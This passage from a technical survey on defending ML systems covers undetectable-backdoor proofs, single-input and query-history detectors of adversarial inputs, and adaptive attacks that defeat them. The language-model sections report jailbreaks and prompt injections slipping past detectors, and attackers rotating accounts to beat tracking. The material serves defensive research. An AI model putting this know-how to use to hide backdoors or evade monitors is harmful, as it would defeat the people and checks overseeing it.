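Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of the detectors, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any yet built. One detector's results on small colour images implied a classifier with 75% accuracy, while the best existing classifier had 30% accuracy against changes of the same size. Each claim could be an unnoticed breakthrough, so the theorem doesn't prove any of them false. But most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

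The theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector where no equally strong fast classifier exists, because the search in step 2 may take impossibly long for a neural network. Tramèr doubts that this difference in speed explains the published results, since nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by giving them more time to answer, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits them instead. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, such as a sticker on part of an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size violates the triangle inequality.

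The theorem assumes that the detector sees only the input, but a real defender can also use information about the account, the device and earlier queries. Detectors that search query histories face a mathematical trade-off of their own, however. A defender who holds a signed hash of the original input can detect any change by comparing hashes. This works for a document from a known publisher but not for a file that nobody has seen before.

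### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An organisation that buys a model has no earlier version to compare it with. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor such that no efficient test can tell the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The attacker can trigger the backdoor on any input by making a slight change worked out with a secret key.

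The *black-box* version of the theorem applies to any classifier when the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. It assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures can be built from these functions. The backdoored model departs from normal behaviour only when the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Testing fails because the tester cannot feasibly guess a signature. If a trigger had to contain one particular 128-bit code, for example, a tester who tried a billion codes a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

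Someone who could read the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but still could not produce an input that triggers it. Seeing some triggering inputs does not help anyone make new ones, so a threat hunter who finds one in the query log cannot use it to predict the next.

In the *white-box* version, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. This guarantee is much stronger, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, both of which start from a large set of random numbers. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them.

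Finding the pattern in one kind of model, called random Fourier features, would require solving hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems. Finding it in the other kind, a network with a single hidden layer, would require solving the planted clique problem, which is to find a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph. A fast method for either problem would remove the corresponding guarantee. Unlike the black-box version, the random Fourier features backdoor is triggered by the same change on every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can trigger the backdoor on any other input.

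Three papers from 2026 bring the white-box result closer to practice. In one of them, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the lattice version with ordinary scientific software, which shows that the attack needs no special cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models, but a handful of failed tests is little evidence that every efficient test would fail. That broader claim still depends on the lattice assumption.

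Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the guarantee to commonly used kinds of image classifiers, which an attacker can alter after training. They assume no efficient method can find a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates of noisy data. The three existing backdoor scanners they tried had an average advantage over guessing of 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

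*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a class of deep networks for which honest and backdoored training produce almost the same distribution of models, so even a test with unlimited computing power would do little better than guessing. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that gives almost the same output. Honest networks in the class contain such pairs too, so finding one would not prove tampering, but nobody without the backdoor can find them efficiently. The class includes only networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers, whose later layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

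### How provenance changes the problem

In all these theorems, the tester has to judge a finished model without trustworthy evidence of how it was made. Choudhary and colleagues state explicitly that their buyer sees only the delivered weights. A signed hash from the original publisher would expose any later change to the model, however well the attacker hid the backdoor, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

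Their proof has another gap that a defender might use. It shows that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from a clean model with random noise added to some of its weights, not from the clean model itself, so a test for the noise remains possible in principle. Choudhary and colleagues answer that such a test would wrongly reject harmless models. A defender who hardly ever receives a model with unexplained noise in its weights might accept those errors.

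When the attacker tampers only with random numbers, the defender needs to control where those numbers come from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. The trainer would also have to prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure, which adds considerably to its work. A log of the random numbers would not be enough, since the tampered ones look random too. The approach suits a customer who is only renting computers, and is much harder to apply when the provider also designs the training.

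An honest trainer could also use the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues to prove who trained a model, by planting the secret and revealing it later. Anyone could check the proof by running the model on two inputs, but no one but the trainer could efficiently produce it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed one such method, which averages the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input. It works against triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network has an equivalent version that the standard training method leaves unchanged, so further training does not reliably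 remove a backdoor either.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, took a different approach, borrowed from 1980s research on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program does arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 100, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 30 and 45, a user picks a random number, say 72, and asks the program for 30 + 72, then 45 − 72, then the sum of the two results. The correct answers are 2, 73 and 75.

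Each of the three questions has about a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. If the program gets 30 + 45 wrong, this does no harm, because the method almost never gives the program that sum.

The same idea works for a model if the true answers roughly follow a linear rule, like the toy malware detector's scoring formula. To estimate the answer for an input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, gets the model's outputs for those two, and extends the line through those outputs to the original input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. Each random input looks like an ordinary one on its own, so an attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs rarely affects the result. Averaging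 the model's outputs over noisy copies of an input lacks this protection, because the attacker can corrupt everything close to that input.

The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features. However, it loses precision because extending the line magnifies small errors. On a problem with 1,000 features, the basic version needs a model accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs to give an answer accurate to within 1 unit. If the errors in the true labels are random and not malicious, an improved version magnifies them less. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give methods for polynomial rules and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

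The method guarantees that the answers will be essentially the same whether or not someone planted a backdoor, with good accuracy on average. The defender can check everything the guarantee assumes about the attacker's model by measuring the model's accuracy on a sample. The guarantee also assumes that the true labels follow one of these simple rules. The defender may have to take this on trust, and the labels for real malware probably don't follow such a rule. A defender with trustworthy training data and enough computing power can avoid this assumption by training a new model, but the method is meant to make retraining unnecessary.

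### When detection is possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoor detection as a game in which the defender sees one input while the model is in use and has to decide whether it is a trigger. This task is easier than judging a whole model.

1. The attacker chooses an original model from some class of models, along with the distribution that inputs come from.
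2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may differ on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time only if ε is far below 1/d, where d is the *VC dimension* of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that the class's models can label in every possible combination. When d is small, the class is inflexible, so it is hard to change a model's output on one input without changing its output on others.

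The winning strategy uses this inflexibility. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect model, fits a fresh model from the class to those labels, and uses it to predict the label of the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect model's. The samples are small enough that most contain none of the altered inputs, but large enough for the fresh model to learn the normal behaviour.

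If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in 10 million, the chance of a wrong verdict is roughly 0.15% using the proof's constants. If the backdoor changes one input in 10,000, the proof gives no guarantee. For neural networks, d tends to rise with the number of weights, which can be in the billions, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

The strategy can also take too long to run, but Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. Decision trees reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, a defence for them can be as quick as running the tree once, because the defender only has to flag inputs that need unusually many questions. Only about one random input in a billion reaches a 30th question along a given path, so a backdoor that changes very few answers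 has to sit at the end of a long path.

However, no fast defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size if programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers call this kind of scrambling *indistinguishability obfuscation* and have constructed it from well-studied assumptions, though it remains impractical.

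The game favours the defender by drawing the trigger at random, whereas a real attacker would choose it, but the defender doesn't get the original model. A defender with a trusted earlier copy could defeat even the scrambled backdoor by running the input through both models and comparing the answers, which must differ on the trigger under the rules of the game. In practice, legitimate updates also change some answers, so a disagreement would be a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack.

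How well an attacker can hide a backdoor also depends on how it gets into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training data. The attack works only if the model learns the rule from those examples. A defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker cannot install it.

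Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers and 10,000 poisoned triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the sequence, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both stayed near chance, at about 50%. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

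The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or craft the poisoned inputs around the secret. Good provenance records for the weights and the random numbers would rule out the first two. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, and someone who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor has none. In Kaneko's tests, a practical backdoor scanner could supply them for simple triggers but mostly failed when the trigger required ten separate strings at once. The other possible sources are deliberate attack testing, incident investigations and hunts that uncover a batch of poisoned training data.

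## Laboratory tests of detectors that judge one input at a time

Tramèr's theorem suggests that a detector that sees only the input will struggle against an adaptive attacker, but it doesn't give detection rates for real software, which researchers measure in laboratory tests. They alter inputs until a trained classifier gets them wrong, then count how many altered and unaltered inputs the detector flags. The results depend most on whether the attacker took the detector into account when altering the inputs.

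### Four signs of an altered input

The most direct approach is to measure how far an input lies from the data the model learned from. A standard measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is expressed in units of the data's usual spread. The attacker's altered file had a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, and it passed the toy malware detector with a score of −0.1. A distance detector would handle this file as follows.

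1. Calculate the average and the standard deviation (the typical spread) of each feature among the legitimate training files. Suppose that the averages are 0.3 for a and 0.6 for b, and that both standard deviations are 0.1.
2. Count how many standard deviations separate the new file from each average. Here there are 5 for a and 1 for b.
3. Combine the two by taking the square root of 5² + 1², which is about 5.1.
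4. Flag the file if the result exceeds a threshold, say 3, that few legitimate files reach.

The full formula also allows for features that tend to rise and fall together.

Other detectors simplify the input and check whether the classifier changes its answer. An attacker's changes are often finely tuned, so simplifying the input may remove them. For images, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) gives the examples of storing each pixel with fewer brightness levels and smoothing over neighbouring pixels. For the toy file, the steps might be as follows.

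1. Classify the file as it is. Its score of −0.1 means "legitimate".
2. Round each feature to the nearest 0.5, which gives a = 1 and b = 0.5.
3. Classify the rounded version. Its score of 0.5 means "malicious".
4. Flag the file, because the two answers differ.

A typical legitimate file, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, scores −1 before rounding and −0.5 after, so its verdict stays the same. Feature squeezing, a well-known 2018 method, compares the probabilities the classifier gives each category, which can reveal a shift too small to change the verdict.

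A detector can also examine a neural network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer produces as the network processes an input. An adversarial example may look normal but still produce unusual activations. GraphRectify, from October 2026, includes a detector that checks how the activations in different layers relate to one another.

1. Record the activations at four depths of the classifier and condense each set into 128 numbers.
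2. Measure how similar each set is to the others.
3. Blend each set with the ones it resembles, and do this twice.
4. Summarise the result, including how far the related sets still disagree, and convert the summary into a probability that the input is adversarial.

The detector learns what to look for from pairs of images, one clean and one adversarial.

Finally, a defender can train a second model to check the first. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) calls the second model the verifier.

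1. Copy the trained classifier. The original stays fixed, and the copy becomes the verifier.
2. Alter each training image so that the classifier puts it in a wrong category and the verifier struggles with it too. The altered image should also produce activations like those of a genuine member of the wrong category, a pattern that the method calls an activation signature.
3. Train the verifier to recover the true label of the altered image, while still agreeing with the classifier on clean images. Keep producing new altered images as the verifier improves.
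4. In use, give each input to both models. The suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer.

If the classifier's answer is "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. Each category has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of harmless images score above it.

### How adaptive attacks changed the tests

Early developers often tested their detectors against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and the results looked good. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detection methods and bypassed all of them. A detector calculates its score from the input, so an attacker who knows the calculation can look for an input that both fools the classifier and gets a low detector score.

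In the toy example, an attacker who knows about the distance and rounding checks can move the file further, to a = 0.4 and b = 0.7. The file then scores −0.9 and lies only 1.4 standard deviations from the legitimate average, and rounding does not change its verdict. Such a large change may stop the malware from working, so the checks still make the attack harder.

A badly designed adaptive attack makes any detector look strong in testing. Many white-box attacks follow the *gradient*, which shows how each small change to the input would affect a score. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that some defences only hide the gradient, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist and a better attack can find them. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. In the same year, Croce and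 Hein released AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no manual tuning.

As a result, researchers now expect much more of a test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's paper on the verifier says a test must attack each detector directly, check that the altered inputs stay within the permitted size of change, and report how often the attack fools the classifier. Otherwise, a detector may score well only because the attack was too weak to matter.

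They applied this standard to four older types of detector. One used a simplified Mahalanobis distance, two used the classifier's confidence in its answers, and one used activations. Each missed between 97% and 100% of successful attacks. On small colour photographs, the distance detector's AUROC was below 0.01, meaning it scored nearly every adversarial example as more normal than nearly every harmless image. Reversing its verdicts would not help for long, since an attacker who learned of the reversal could aim for a different score.

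### How well the verifier withstood attack

The verifier did much better than the older detectors but still missed more than half of the attacks in the main test. The experiments used images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs, but fewer labelled examples). For each attack, Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 altered images that had fooled the classifier into choosing a particular wrong category. They repeated the experiments three times with different random starting points.

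The main attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Another attack limited the overall size of the change instead, so it could alter a few pixels by more than 8 levels. The verifier was trained only against the main attack. The table gives average results against attackers who knew how the verifier worked.

| Images | AUROC, main attack | Main attack flagged at a 1% false positive rate | Main attack flagged at a 5% false positive rate | Other attack flagged at a 5% false positive rate |
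|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 22% | 39% | 3% |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 25% | 42% | 2% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 29% | 47% | 62% |

The verifier's results were almost the same for the main attack and for two attack methods it had not seen before that had the same limit per pixel. Changing the limit mattered much more. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the verifier flagged a smaller share of images from the attack with a different limit than of harmless images. A real attacker can choose any kind of change that works, so the results in the last column are a reason not to rely on those in the two columns before it.

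Most of the verifier's strength came from training against attacks aimed at the verifier itself. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against the main attack fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, and the share of attacks that got past the verifier rose from 53.80% to 99.80%.

The activation signatures did not improve detection. On CIFAR-10, 57% of the main attack's images got past the full verifier, compared with 51% for a version trained without signatures. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on clean images, though it was still about 8 percentage points less accurate than the classifier. The answers still come from the classifier, so this gap doesn't make them less accurate, but it can cause the verifier to flag correct answers.

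### Moving a detector to a new network

A detector that uses a classifier's activations may become useless when an organisation upgrades the classifier, because the activations change. In the GraphRectify experiments, a detector moved to a new network without adjustment had an average AUROC of 0.299.

GraphRectify keeps the part of the detector that compares depths and trains a new part to translate the new network's activations into the form the detector requires. The translation uses the old network's activations for the same input as a reference, so both networks must run for every check.

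Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this on the same three image datasets, with three pairs of old and new networks and four attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. The transferred detector had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The advantage was larger when the two networks had different designs (0.850 against 0.781). With only 1% of the training data for the new network, however, the detector trained from scratch did better (0.789 against 0.764). A defender who has just replaced a model and has few examples for it may therefore gain nothing from the transfer.

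These AUROCs are higher than the verifier's, which is surprising because GraphRectify's detector trained only on attacks aimed at the classifier, and the verifier became almost useless when it trained without attacks aimed at itself. The simpler activation detector in the verifier experiments also failed under direct attack, with an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.37. GraphRectify's comparison of depths may be harder to fool, but the attacks used to test it may also have been weaker. They always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, and a different balance might have worked better. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for tests with stronger adaptive attacks. Until someone runs them, the AUROC of 0.877 is better evidence that a detector can still work on a different network than that it can withstand a determined attacker.

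### Patches in front of a camera

An attacker can use an adversarial patch, such as a sticker or a print on clothing, by placing it in the camera's view, without access to the image file. Software that locates people in pictures may fail to detect a person wearing a suitable patch.

Adversarial patches tend to produce dense groups of strong activations in a network's first layer. Earlier detectors set one threshold for what counts as strong, which gave an attacker a fixed value to stay below. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses many thresholds instead.

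1. Combine the first layer's activations into a single map of the image.
2. At each threshold, mark every point on the map that exceeds it.
3. Group the marked points into clusters, and record the number of points, the number of clusters and how spread out the clusters are.
4. Give the curves that show how these figures change across the thresholds to a small neural network, which judges whether the image contains a patch.

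These steps do not depend on the number of patches, whereas many earlier defences assumed only one. SpaNN's accuracy was at least 86.1% for models that locate objects and 96.6% for models that classify whole images, however many patches the image contained.

Developers of patch defences have often tested them with different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attack methods, 11 models that locate objects, and 94,000 images. The main measure was average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a model finds the people in a picture. It averaged 31 without a defence and about 76 with each of the best three, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard.

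NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the models best, despite being only average at marking where the patches were. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a defence by how well the model finds people after the defence is applied. A threat hunter searching stored footage, however, is looking for the patches themselves and may reasonably prefer NAPGuard.

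Patches that looked like natural pictures were the hardest to counter. Most defences barely improved the models' results against them, though these patches also did less damage to begin with. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the patches used to train defences. When they retrained three defences on a broader collection, average precision rose by a mean of 15 points. Against one type of patch absent from the new training data, one defence improved from 4 to 71, but another improved only from 18 to 22.

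Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences. PAD was among those that held up relatively well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its use of a complex model, which makes attacks hard to optimise. That is weak reassurance, since many earlier defences seemed strong only because their gradients were hidden. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it sometimes mistook people for patches.

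Two of the 11 defences have mathematical guarantees, but these apply only up to a certain number and size of patches. Against one attack within those limits, the two scored about 70, while PAD and NutNet scored above 80.

### Detectors for language models

Attacks on language models are often *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Detectors that learn from labelled examples of jailbreaks may miss new kinds. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, September 2026) presents a distance detector that learns only from harmless examples.

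1. Collect about 206,000 harmless exchanges and record the language model's activations at the end of each answer.
2. Convert each record into a list of 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to describe activations in this way, does the conversion.
3. Sort the lists into 50 to 200 clusters of similar exchanges, and keep only the features that are active most often.
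4. For a new exchange, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences between its average features and the new ones. A total above the threshold raises an alert.

On five models with at least 8 billion weights, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 26% to 68% of the unsafe examples, depending on the model. A simple detector trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 90% to 96%, so doing without labels greatly reduces the detection rate when the attacks are of a known kind.

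A distance detector can also flag harmless text because it is unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the training data, keeping the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on familiar text. The false positive rate on the new text ranged from 12% to 92% across six models. Adjusting the scores with a labelled sample of 1% of the new harmless text and 1% of the unsafe examples reduced the rate to 4% or less. To make this adjustment, a defender would first have to notice the problem and then label the sample.

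Chen and colleagues also tried an existing adaptive jailbreak method on two of the models, using 50 harmful requests for each. It succeeded with 49 requests on one model and 47 on the other, and the detector flagged none of the 100 attempts. The method adapted only to the model's refusals, without using the detector's score, so an attacker who targeted both should do at least as well. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their detector withstands adaptive attacks. They point out that a detector can rank a fixed set of attacks well and still miss every attack that an adversary adapts to score below its threshold.

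*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) is an independent researcher's evaluation of their own tool for detecting prompt injection. On three outside collections of attacks, a version that relied on matching known patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler attacks hidden in other text.

A more flexible detector in the same tool, which recognises reworded versions of known attacks, caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none of 20 after the attacker adapted to its matching rules. Another detector, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, fell from catching every attack to catching none after the attacker adapted to it. The complete tool still caught all 20 of the attacks that had evaded the style detector. This is encouraging for defenders who combine different signals, but the test used only 20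 inputs and the attacker had adapted to only one of the signals. Published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have often failed once attackers adapted to them, as Munirathinam recounts.

### Using the scores in a hunt

These detectors can run with little compute. The verifier needed between 0.4 and 1.4 milliseconds per image, so an organisation could score every input and keep the scores in its query log. The low base rate of attacks is again the difficulty. In the earlier example of 10 million queries a day, a 5% false positive rate would produce about 500,000 false alerts a day.

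The scores are more useful for sorting a small set of inputs that a hypothesis has already picked out, such as the files that one account submitted last week. They can move careless attacks, including copies of published attacks and prompts that openly tell a model to ignore its instructions, to the top of the list. The hunter should also compare the current alert rate with the rate when the threshold was set. A sudden rise may only mean that new customers are sending unfamiliar but harmless inputs. Chen and colleagues warn that operators may respond to such false alarms by loosening the threshold, which lets more real attacks through.

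A low score deserves much less trust than a high one. Suppose a hunter thinks a file has a 50% chance of being adversarial, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate does not flag it. If the hunter knows the attacker is careless and the detector catches 95% of careless attacks, the chance falls to 5%. If the attacker is adaptive and the detector catches only 39% of attacks, as the verifier did on CIFAR-10, the chance falls only to about 39%. If the detector catches no adaptive attacks, as in the jailbreak test, the chance rises slightly, to 51%. The hunter seldom knows which kind of attacker sent the file, so a low score alone is a poor reason to close an investigation.

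## Laboratory tests of detectors that search query histories

Stateful detection gives a defender more evidence than a single input does. It is also the form of detection closest to threat hunting, and it automates the kind of search that found five near-identical files with falling scores in the toy malware detector's log.

### Why black-box attackers send similar queries

A black-box attacker who relies on repeated queries has to learn from the model's answers which changes push it towards an error. If the model returns only a category and no score, each answer reveals very little, so the attacker has to sample many points around the same input to find a useful direction. The finished adversarial example must also resemble the original, which keeps the search in a small region. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, consecutive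 attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two harmless images.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar et al., 2023) describes the parts that these detectors share and how they work together.

1. A *feature extractor* turns each query into a short description, so that similar queries get similar descriptions.
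2. A *store* keeps the descriptions of recent queries.
3. A *similarity test* compares the new description with the stored ones.
4. If the match is closer than a threshold allows, the system acts, for example by rejecting the query or banning the account.

A false alarm is harsh on a customer if it leads to a ban, but only a nuisance if it leads to a rejected query. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes a milder response, in which the system returns a cached prediction. A customer who sends nearly the same photograph twice then gets a usable answer, and an attacker should learn little from it.

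### One store per account or one for everyone

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector of this type. It was built for small colour photographs and kept a separate query history for each account. A neural network condensed each photograph into 256 numbers. The detector found the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and raised an alert if their average distance from the new query was too small. The threshold was set so that only 0.1% of ordinary training images would have triggered an alert.

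Chen, Carlini and Wagner assumed that the service would cancel an account at each alert, so they measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would need. One standard attack took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alerts, or one every 51 queries. The detector needed 50 earlier queries before it could raise an alert, so it caught the attack almost as soon as it could. Their best adaptive attack still set off about 100 alerts for each adversarial example.

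Whether 100 accounts are a serious obstacle depends on how hard it is to open one. Li, Shan and colleagues point out that online attackers commonly control many accounts and can share progress among them. When the researchers tested the 2019 detector against an attacker who continued after each ban, the attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Because the detector cleared its history after every alert, it flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries.

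With a global store, the detector compares each query with everyone's earlier queries, so attackers gain nothing by switching accounts. However, it has to search a much larger collection, which contains far more harmless queries that it could mistake for an attack. It also compares one customer's data with another's, which some contracts may not allow.

Strong identity checks help with both designs. They make per-account stores more useful because new accounts are harder to get. A public service that asks only for an email address gains little from banning an account, but an attacker would struggle to obtain 100 accounts on a company system where each belongs to an employee with a registered device. With a global store, the hunter can use the identities in the policy enforcement point's log to find which accounts sent the matching queries. If 40 accounts each sent a few variants of one file,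 they are probably working together.

Detectors of language model misuse face the same problem. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes a defender who tracks each user's past queries and responses under a stable identifier, but acknowledges that attackers may try to evade this tracking by rotating accounts.

### How Blacklight works

Blacklight uses a global store and makes it fast to search by reducing each image to a small set of hashes.

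1. **Quantise.** Divide each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255, into steps of 50, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. **Hash the segments.** Write the pixels out in one long row, slide a window along it one value at a time, and hash the contents of each window together with a secret random value called a salt. The window covers 20 or 50 values, depending on the images.
3. **Keep a fingerprint.** Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50.
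4. **Count overlaps.** Flag the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier query.

A toy version has images of eight pixels, windows of three and fingerprints of four hashes. It flags a query that shares more than two of them. For a window with quantised values a, b and c, the toy hash is

hash = (37a + 11b + 53c + 25) mod 97

where 25 is the salt. The second image below is the first with every pixel changed by 3, and the third is unrelated.

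| Image | Pixels | Quantised | Hashes | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 60, 130, 210, 170, 90, 30, 102 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, 0, 2 | 45, 5, 11, 65, 50, 71 | 71, 65, 50, 45 |
| Altered | 15, 57, 133, 207, 173, 93, 27, 99 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, 0, 1 | 45, 5, 11, 65, 50, 18 | 65, 50, 45, 18 |
| Unrelated | 200, 180, 20, 70, 240, 140, 190, 10 | 4, 3, 0, 1, 4, 2, 3, 0 | 12, 92, 54, 18, 63, 35 | 92, 63, 54, 35 |

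Only the last pixel of the altered image crossed a boundary between steps, so only one of its six hashes changed. It shares three hashes with the original, so the detector flags it. The unrelated image shares none. An attacker cannot feasibly reverse the hashes and does not know the secret salt, so they cannot work out which segments of an image will end up in its fingerprint.

In the original tests of Blacklight, Li, Shan and colleagues ran five attacks on four image collections, and Blacklight detected every attack before it finished. Four of the attacks set off an alert after an average of two to seven queries, and the fifth after 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rate was below 0.1%.

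Adaptive attackers later defeated such detectors, in part by learning about the detection rule from each rejection. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured an average success rate of 78% for such attacks against Blacklight. A hunter who searches the logs afterwards gives the attacker no such feedback, but the attack may already have succeeded.

### Looking at the whole run of queries

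Blacklight compares queries in pairs, so an attacker can evade it by keeping the queries in every pair just different enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues addressed this with a method from network intrusion detection, where analysts link logged events into a graph to reconstruct an attack.

1. Link each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless even that one is too different.
2. Add up the similarities along the links in each connected group.
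3. Use a statistical test for outliers to pick out groups with unusually high totals.
4. Have a small neural network examine the shape of each such group. Attack queries tend to spread out around a point, move forward and spread out again, while harmless ones cluster at random.

Suppose a pairwise detector flags any two queries with a similarity above 0.5. It would miss a series of 20 attack queries in which each query after the first has a similarity of 0.4 to an earlier one. But those 19 similarities add up to 7.6, while the two similarities of 0.3 that link three holiday photographs add up to only 0.6.

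In tests where 1% of the queries were attacks, this method caught 96% of the attack queries with a false positive rate of 0.04%. The adaptive attacks that had beaten Blacklight succeeded 4% of the time on average. They did best on small photographs, where one attack succeeded 20% of the time, because attacking some images took fewer than ten queries and the detector examines only groups of more than 15. Other researchers had designed these attacks against pairwise detectors, so an attack designed to evade the graph might do better.

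### The trade-off between catching attacks and flagging harmless queries

Hooda and colleagues proved an upper limit on the detection rate for any given false positive rate. They consider an attacker who adds random noise to an image to learn how the model responds, and a detector that compares the noisy version with the original. In slightly rearranged form, the theorem is

t ≤ P(d/2, R²/(2β²)), where R = (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − f)

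The quantities are as follows.

- t is the detection rate, the chance that the detector matches the noisy image to the original.
- f is the false positive rate, the chance that two harmless images match.
- d is the number of values in an image, such as 3,072 for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels.
- β is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value.
- M is the average distance between two harmless images.
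- K_U and K_L are the most and the least by which the feature extractor can stretch a distance.
- P is the regularised lower incomplete gamma function. Here it equals the chance that the noise, measured as a distance, is no longer than R.

To prove this, let τ be the threshold, the greatest distance between two descriptions that still counts as a match. The extractor stretches the noise by a factor of at least K_L, so a match requires noise no longer than τ/K_L. Any two harmless images closer than τ/K_U match. By Markov's inequality, at most a share K_U × M/τ of harmless pairs are farther apart than that, so f is at least 1 − K_U × M/τ. Therefore τ is at most K_U × M/(1 − f), and dividing this bound by K_L gives R.

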